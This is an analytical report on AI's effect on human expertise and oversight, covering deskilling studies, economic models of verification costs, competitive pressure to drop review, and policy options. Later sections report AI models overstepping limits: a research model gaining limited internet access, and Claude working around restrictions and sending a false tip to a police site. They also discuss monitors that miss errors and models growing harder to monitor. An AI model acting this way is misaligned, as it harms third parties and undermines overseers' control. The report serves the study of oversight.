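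*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls the resulting loss of future experts the "Missing Junior Loop" and includes it in a wider model of an economy limited by how much people can verify. In the model's equation, new expertise depends on study multiplied by practice, each raised to a power that reflects its importance, so neither can fully replace the other. If the powers are 0.3 for study and 0.7 for practice, cutting practice by 90% cuts the flow of new expertise by 80%. Doubling study time would then raise it to only about a quarter of its original level.

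The shortage would take years to appear. If retirement and forgetting reduced existing expertise by 5% a year, about 60% would remain after a decade. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI depend mainly on experts who developed their judgment before AI existed.

Catalini and colleagues also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts train their own replacements. When a lawyer corrects an AI's draft, her firm can record the correction and use it to train the next version, so the unusual cases she solves become ordinary ones for the AI. Refusing to help would protect her only if other experts refused too, and one of them will probably agree to be paid for it.

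The curse hurts the lawyer's wages but doesn't necessarily weaken oversight. If the AI learned everything she knows, the firm would make fewer mistakes and need fewer experts. The danger is that the AI learns only part of what she knows. Recorded corrections cover only the mistakes somebody noticed, so the AI could take over enough of the work to end junior training without learning to handle the cases that still need an expert.

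### Do experienced people lose their skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced Polish doctors before and after their clinics started using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that across 1,443 procedures done without AI, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% before the clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards.

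The study wasn't randomised, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published criticisms. The before and after groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no clear loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

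| Share of procedures with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | n/a | 22.4% |
| Norwegian doctors, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian doctors, less experienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Six of the Norwegian doctors did worse after they stopped using AI than before they started, five did better and two stayed about the same. But the trial can't rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, and ordinary learning over the two years could have hidden a loss.

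Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may have been temporary, because they were still using AI for other patients. That would reassure a doctor who stops using AI, but it would be less reassuring for a hospital that relies on her as a fallback, because she would have to take over when the AI failed, right after months of using it.

Evidence from other jobs is more encouraging for experienced staff. A trial reported in the newsletter The Signal gave some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms access to AI for three months. In a later task without AI, those given access outperformed the other lawyers by 0.32 standard deviations overall and by 0.45 among senior lawyers. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, adds that junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. Yao also cites call-centre staff who worked faster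 during outages of their AI assistant than they had before getting it.

### Do beginners acquire it?

Beginners seem to be at greater risk, because AI can do the work they would otherwise learn from. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software engineers write code with a programming library they hadn't used before. According to Anthropic, the 52 engineers were mostly junior, and those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz right afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was widest on finding and explaining errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

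How the engineers used the AI seemed to matter. Four who let it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have just asked better questions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that short experiments like this don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

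Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it, such as more problems solved at the first attempt. Among programmers who never reached the major contests that ban AI, those with markedly stronger signs gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall equal to 6% of the average gain. Among recent entrants who did reach one of those contests, a larger increase in these signs was associated with higher team scores. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds screen out people who use AI in place of practice.

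Beginners can also learn from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of only six doctors, found that those who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it.

### Fewer junior jobs

Beginners can't learn on the job if firms don't hire them. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used the résumés of 65 million American workers to compare firms that adopted generative AI with firms that didn't. According to Lichtinger's summary in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, junior employment fell sharply at the adopting firms relative to the others, while senior employment hardly changed.

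Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so other differences between adopters and non-adopters might explain part of the fall in junior hiring. Hiring fewer juniors also doesn't always leave a firm with too few experts later. A firm that used to train ten juniors for every two senior posts could train five and still have more candidates than posts. But the pattern is what the Missing Junior Loop predicts, and stable senior employment shows only that firms still have experts now.

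People in the remaining jobs also get less practice. In a survey reported in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), 82% of software engineers said they spent less time writing code, and their work had shifted towards checking it.

### Keeping people skilled, and paying for it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They want firms to schedule regular work without AI, rotate reviewers between tasks, enforce breaks and use planted test cases to decide who needs rest or retraining. They also want developers to build tools that prompt reviewers for their own view before showing the AI's. The paper is a position paper without new data. The colonoscopy results suggest that its claim about overseers is too strong for experienced people.

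They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers count every approval as a success when training an AI, hurried approvals could teach it to write plans that are easy to skim instead of easy to check. Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, because agents take actions, while search engines only return results for people to judge.

Evidence from education supports redesigning AI tools. Yao describes a trial in which ordinary ChatGPT access raised high-school students' mathematics practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades by 17% on exams taken without AI. A version that gave hints avoided the loss. Whether people should always think before consulting AI is less clear. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a trial in which law students who used AI early later did better without it.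 However, Midwest Frontier AI points out that the comparison group also used AI, as a final editor.

As AI improves, firms lose more output when staff regularly work without it. If AI makes an engineer 25% more productive, working without it one day in ten reduces her output by 2%. If AI makes her ten times as productive, the same day without it reduces her output by 9%. Practicing on simulated cases also takes time from real work, but it can cover years' worth of rare failures in a week. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to make realistic simulations much cheaper. They describe this as a change from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice". From a simulation, however, people can learn only about the failures its designers thought of.

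By Becker's reasoning, workers would pay for training in any skill they can take to another employer. An AI can do the junior accountant's work for about $10,000 a year, so she would have to accept that salary, which few people could live on. Firms have more reason to pay for training in their own systems, because that knowledge is worth less to a rival. Clients might pay for skilled staff if they value a firm's ability to take over when AI fails, and an insurer that audits skills could make the firm's promise to keep such staff credible.

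Unless firms share the cost of training juniors, some will pay for it while their competitors hire the people they trained. A professional body could require every member firm to train juniors, or a government could tax all firms in an industry and pay those that do the training. Either would reduce the advantage of relying on other firms' training, and customers would probably bear part of the cost through higher prices. AI developers would pay to change their tools so that users think harder, but they may hesitate because users may dislike such systems, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

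## Does competition wear down human oversight, and what follows for control of advanced AI?

A firm that trains juniors or reviews its AI's decisions has higher costs than a rival that does neither. If review prevents losses the firm would bear itself, paying for it helps the firm compete. But if other people would bear the losses, a rival that skips review can charge less and take the firm's customers.

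### Two costs that move apart

Catalini and colleagues, whose account of missing juniors is part of a larger model, expect unchecked AI to spread because doing work with AI gets cheaper much faster than checking it. They rank tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. In the simplest version of their model, having an AI do task *i* costs

*i* / *K*,

where *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. When *K* doubles, the cost of automating every task halves. Having a person verify the result costs

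*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the wage, *t* is the time until it becomes clear whether the result was right, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. More computing power does nothing to reduce this cost.

A firm uses AI for a task if the AI costs less than the wage. It can afford to have a person check the result if checking costs less than the budget *B*, the most anyone will pay for safety. These two thresholds divide work into four zones, shown here with an example task in each.

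| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: matching invoices to orders | Runaway risk zone: planning a pension fund's next 20 years |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: repairing a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: mentoring a young scientist |

The runaway risk zone is the dangerous one, because firms save money by using AI there and nobody will pay for human verification. The table shows how many tasks end up in that zone if people can affordably verify half of all tasks and *K* keeps growing.

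| Tasks that AI does more cheaply than people | Unverified, if the easiest tasks to automate are also the easiest to verify | Unverified, if the two are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 80% | 30% | 40% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle column, no problem appears until AI has taken over half of all tasks. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular AI tools produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. If that pattern holds, firms' good experience with those tools is a poor guide to later ones.

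The last row follows from the equations if *K* grows without limit and the share of tasks that people can verify stays fixed. Catalini and colleagues also derive that this share shrinks, or at best stays the same, if reviewers lose experience. But they assume the growth of *K*, the wage and the budget, and they assume that automation takes away the practice that builds experience. Their plotted curves are illustrations, so a firm can't use the model to predict when it will reach the danger zone.

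Even where firms preserve human experience, it may not lower the cost of verification. If a reviewer with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much per hour, each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues expect this in the most advanced fields, where few people can do the checking.

Catalini and colleagues' formula for verification is open to doubt because it counts the wait for an outcome as part of the cost of checking. An actuary might find a mistake in a 20-year pension plan in an afternoon. They reply that whoever approves the plan is responsible for it for all 20 years. That responsibility justifies a higher fee for approval, but it also makes finding the mistake more valuable. The break-even rule separates the cost of looking, *c*, from the damage, *L*, and a larger *L* justifies more review. In the model, liability can also raise the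 budget *B*, so whether a long wait increases or reduces checking depends on numbers that nobody has estimated.

### Can AI make checking cheap as well?

The model's most important assumption, that verification stays expensive, already looks wrong for some work. *VeriHarness* (2026) tests an AI system that compares ten attempts at the same long task and selects one, at a cost of $1.44 per task with a small model and $3.92 with a large one. At $50 an hour, $3.92 buys less than five minutes of a person's time.

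*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' work against a list of criteria, fetching only the evidence needed for each one. The system's positive verdicts were right 94% of the time, and it gave a positive verdict in 97% of the cases that deserved one. Another system that read only the agent's final answer did much worse. A firm that uses an AI reviewer to cut the cost of checking therefore has to let it see what the agent did.

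*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of output that are hard to verify. Some are hard to verify only because nobody has built the tools, so the difficulty should fade as tools improve. Others need professional judgment or knowledge of the circumstances, and without an expert's assessment a customer may not be able to tell whether they were right, even after using them.

Catalini and colleagues include AI reviewers in their model, at a cost that falls as *K* grows. They assume that agents drift away from what people want much faster when AI does the checking, because the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are a real problem, as in the *VeriHarness* tests, where the checker sometimes upheld a wrong claim that appeared in all ten attempts. But how much faster agents drift under AI review is an assumption, and it probably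 makes human review look too good. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. A firm that replaced those people with that AI would have fewer errors, though it might have more trouble noticing the ones that remained.

### Why skipping a check can be rational

The incentive to skip review doesn't depend on any of these disputed assumptions. If a firm bears only a share θ (theta) of the loss from each error, review pays for the firm when

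*p* × *d* × θ × *L* > *c*.

The firm therefore stops reviewing at an error rate 1/θ times the rate at which society would stop. A firm that bears a quarter of the loss stops at an error rate four times society's threshold.

In the earlier example, a $4 review caught half of the errors and each error cost $1,000. Counting the whole loss, whoever bears it, review is worth paying for until the AI's error rate falls to 0.8%. A firm that bears only $250 of each loss stops paying for review when the rate falls to 3.2%. When the AI errs in 2% of cases, dropping review saves this firm $4 in wages and costs it $2.50 in additional errors, so it gains $1.50 per decision while other people lose $7.50.

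Catalini and colleagues reach the same result with a model in which each firm chooses how much to spend on verification. The smaller the share of the harm a firm pays for, the less it spends. They add that one firm's checking produces tools, precedents and knowledge of failures that other firms can use, which gives each firm another reason to check too little. They only sketch this part of the model and leave the full treatment to a later version.

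If the AI's error rate halves every year, the firm in the example drops its reviewers two years too early. By then, review wouldn't be worth $4 even to a firm that bore the whole loss. So the gap between private and social incentives may only make firms drop review sooner than they would have anyway. The gap lasts longer if firms give a better AI bigger decisions. If the loss per error doubles each time the error rate halves, a review is always worth $10 to society and $2.50 to the firm, so the firm never pays for it.

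Even a monopoly would save the $1.50 by skipping review, so none of this requires competition. Competition matters for firms that want to review decisions anyway. At the 2% error rate, a careful firm spends $4 on review and $2.50 on errors, or $6.50 per decision, while its careless rival spends $5 on errors alone. If prices fall to the rival's costs, the careful firm loses $1.50 on every decision. But if both firms had to bear the whole loss from errors, the careful one would spend $14 and the careless one $20, and competition would drive out the careless one. Competition therefore wears down oversight that costs a firm more than it saves, and that depends heavily on who bears the loss.

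### From single firms to the whole economy

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to society at large in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that companies with strict human oversight would be at a serious disadvantage against companies that hand substantial control to AI, and might not survive. People would lose influence because one organisation after another found that it did better without them, and no AI would have to seize power for this to happen.

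Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on people's work. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and productive, and that reason weakens if it is funded by taxes on AI companies' profits. Kulveit and colleagues think dependence on people's work has more influence than deliberate steering, and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it.

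People could lose influence without getting poorer. Labour receives about 60% of American national income. Suppose the economy grew tenfold while that share fell to 6%. Workers would earn as much in total as before, but their smaller share would give businesses less reason to care what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become unaffordable.

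The argument's first step, that competition reduces oversight, fits what happened in software, where human approval of agents' actions went from the default to the exception within a year. It fits aviation poorly, because European airlines compete fiercely and all still fly with two pilots. The two-pilot rule binds all of them, so no airline can undercut the others by breaking it. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that AI operated in a regulatory vacuum, but that was never true of cockpits or medical scans.

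They would answer that companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, which then weakens the rules. The European Union's decision to postpone its human-oversight requirements to December 2027 is consistent with this, though it doesn't show that lobbying caused the delay.

The second step, from less oversight to lost influence, needs more support. Nobody drives a Waymo car, but the company still answers to human passengers, shareholders and regulators. Human influence over the whole economy would disappear only if those people also handed over their choices or lost their income. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume both uninterrupted technical progress and a gradual loss of human power. Given how fast AI advanced in 2026, uninterrupted progress looks like a safer assumption than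 a gradual loss of power, which people can react to while it is happening.

### Oversight as the work that remains

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect almost the opposite. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argued in September 2025 that AI's benefits and harms arise when organisations deploy it, so those organisations and their regulators have many chances to shape the result. Many limits on an AI system lie outside it, in laws, budgets and permissions, so the system can't remove them by getting smarter. They also think that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making its goals match people's, and that such control doesn't look particularly hard.

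In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that most human tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He compares this change to the Industrial Revolution, which also redefined nearly all work.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) outlines the new work that would arise if people stopped approving each step an agent takes. Somebody would still have to decide beforehand what the agent may do, keep enough records to notice when it goes wrong, check the result, repair any damage, and handle complaints. On this account, checking moves to other times and other people, and the total work may not shrink much.

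Narayanan's prediction and the fear of vanishing oversight can both come true. Suppose AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and people review half of them. If AI later makes 100,000 decisions a day and people review 2%, the number of daily reviews rises from 500 to 2,000. Four times as many people might work in oversight while 98% of decisions go unreviewed. A shift in this direction had already begun at the software company where developers reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before but a smaller share of the total.

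The optimistic view holds only if people are better at control than AI, or at least add something to what AI does alone. That is doubtful for routine approvals, because an AI reviewer in Claude Code already does them better than people do. People are probably still needed to decide what an agent should be allowed to do, but a few people can set rules for many agents, so this work may not employ most of the workforce.

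The view also requires the control to work. *No, we're not getting meaningful oversight of AI* argues that regulators, companies and researchers tend to assume meaningful oversight is possible and already happening. According to the paper, such oversight is missing where it would be possible, and in many cases it isn't possible. The Cigna signatures and the low catch rates in experiments support the claim that oversight is missing. They are weaker evidence that it is impossible, since better prompts and fewer cases per reviewer raised catch rates considerably.

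Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to build controls. Radiology and aviation have moved at about that pace. AI companies have moved much faster, and they work with the most capable systems.

### The developers' own oversight

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that by October 2026 its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. Monitoring a training run is a kind of oversight, so some of the control work that Narayanan assigns to people is also going to AI.

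An AI developer gains a lot by letting agents run unattended. An agent that needs a researcher's approval can work only while the researcher is working, perhaps 40 hours a week. Without approvals, it can work all 168 hours, more than four times as long. Few firms in other industries lose so much by requiring human approval.

Incidents push firms back toward human oversight. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August. Such pauses delay research, but the delay may be too short to make firms give up unattended agents. If those agents made a developer's research 25% faster, it would take about seven 11-day pauses in a year to cancel the gain.

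Other people also bear part of the harm. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, usually by working around a restriction. In one case, according to Fortune, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, but if officers had followed it up, they and the people they questioned would have borne the consequences of a mistake in a company's internal test.

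Both companies responded mainly by restricting what their systems could reach. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, and OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without it. OpenAI can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. People then supervise the system and can intervene, but they don't approve each action. A quick halt helps only if somebody notices the problem, and two months passed before anyone found and reported the false police tip. Models are also becoming harder to monitor, as the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

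Rivalry makes it harder for a developer to slow down alone. Catalini and colleagues describe a race in which each side cares about its lead over the other. Suppose a lab's capabilities grow by 10 points a year if it cuts back on oversight and by 7 if it doesn't. If both labs keep their oversight, neither gains a lead. If only one cuts back, it pulls ahead by 3 points a year. If both cut back, neither gains a lead and both have less oversight.

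The outcome depends on how much a lab loses from an incident it causes. If cutting back brings expected losses of 2 points, each lab still does better by cutting back, whatever the other does, and both end up 2 points worse off than if they had both been careful. If the expected losses are 4 points, both labs stay careful without any agreement. The example leaves out harm to everyone else, which could make careful work worthwhile for society even when a lab's own expected losses are far too small to justify it.

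Axios (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect customers from faulty products, but the developer would no longer have to consider customers' reactions or lawsuits, leaving only its own judgment and any regulator's as checks. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

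A day later, AI leaders were arguing in public about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to Axios, some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over that power and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both supported keeping people in charge. Newsweek (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car.

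The distinction is clear for a car, but less clear when the task is deciding who gets a loan, a job interview or an insurance payment. A firm may have good reasons to delegate each of these decisions, and together they determine much of how people live. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, society could hand AI a great deal of power through such choices without anyone proposing it, and a promise never to let AI govern wouldn't prevent that.

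### Policies that change the calculation

Governments can make firms pay for more of the harm from errors or require oversight directly. The table compares the options using the same example, where a firm bears a quarter of each $1,000 loss and a $4 review catches half of the errors. It shows the total costs of reviews and remaining errors per decision, whether they fall on the firm or on others. The untested reviewer catches only 5% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session.

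| Policy | AI errs in 2% of cases | AI errs in 0.2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $20.00 | $2.00 |
| Liability for the full loss | $14.00 | $2.00 |
| Compulsory insurance, same premium for every firm | $20.00 | $2.00 |
| Compulsory insurance, premium based on expected losses | $14.00 | $2.00 |
| Required reviewer, untested | $23.00 | $5.90 |
| Required reviewer with a tested catch rate of 50% | $14.00 | $5.00 |

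Full liability does best because firms then review AI decisions only while review is worth the money, and the regulator doesn't have to know the error rate. It also ends the careless firm's price advantage. But victims have to discover the harm and prove who caused it. If they manage this half of the time, the firm bears only half of the loss on average.

Liability also fails when the damage exceeds what a firm owns. Suppose a firm worth $1 million runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so the risk costs it $1,000 on average. It won't spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance of $100 million, priced according to risk, would raise that cost to about $100,000.

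Catalini and colleagues favour liability backed by compulsory insurance or by capital that firms must set aside. They want governments to first require standard incident reports and records of what agents did, because insurers need this information to price the risk. They concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the widest effects of very advanced AI. Making firms pay after the harm can't fully deal with those effects, however high the premiums.

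A staffing requirement is the simplest rule to write and the easiest to satisfy without any benefit. In the table, an untested reviewer is worse than no policy, because the firm pays her and nearly all the errors remain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late, lacks the resources to check or has no authority to stop anything. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, adds that agents act quickly across many systems, so small mistakes can spread fast. A reviewer who sees only the finished result may be too late to stop them.

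Staffing rules can have purposes other than catching errors. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026), an overview of American human-in-the-loop legislation, starts from predictions of widespread job loss. A rule may be worth having because it preserves jobs, but it should then be judged by the jobs it preserves. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini doubts that limiting AI to assisting people would last under competitive pressure, and would rather see firms invest in monitoring and bring people back when needed. The two-pilot rule shows that such limits can last for decades where a regulator enforces them on everyone, though airlines have never had an alternative they could prove was as safe.

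Testing how many errors reviewers catch would fix the main weakness of staffing rules. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues that somebody has to establish how reliable human oversight is, as with any other check, and that otherwise an unchecked result can pass for one that a person has verified. A regulator could plant 100 known errors in a firm's review queue, which would cost $400 in reviewers' time at $4 per review. The regulator would have to keep changing the errors, or firms would train their reviewers to recognize them.

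A fixed catch-rate requirement still wastes money once the AI is accurate enough. At an error rate of 0.2%, the firm must spend $4 to prevent $1 of harm. Regulators could avoid this by using the tests to inform liability and insurance instead of requiring a reviewer in every case. An insurer could charge less if the firm's reviewers, human or AI, caught more planted errors, and a court could give no credit for a reviewer's signature without such test results. Firms could then choose the cheapest effective reviewer.

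For AI developers, the possible losses are too large for damages or insurance to cover, so rules that apply before an accident matter more. Catalini and colleagues propose limiting how much work agents do, based on the share that goes unverified. Suppose a developer may cause at most 40 units of harmful work, and a tenth of its agents' unverified work is harmful. If 40% of the work goes unverified, its agents may do 1,000 units of work. If the developer cuts the unverified share to 20%, they may do 2,000. Better checking lets the developer grow faster, which reverses the usual incentive. But nobody can reliably measure how much unverified work is harmful, and a developer has a strong incentive to underestimate it.

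An outside tester could at least stage an escape attempt or an unauthorised action, check whether the developer's overseers notice, and time their response. The requirement would have to cover all the leading developers, since one that met it alone would fall behind. Catalini and colleagues suggest that democracies make access to their markets depend on safety standards that outsiders can verify. This would affect foreign companies that want to sell there, but it would do little about models that developers or governments keep for their own use.
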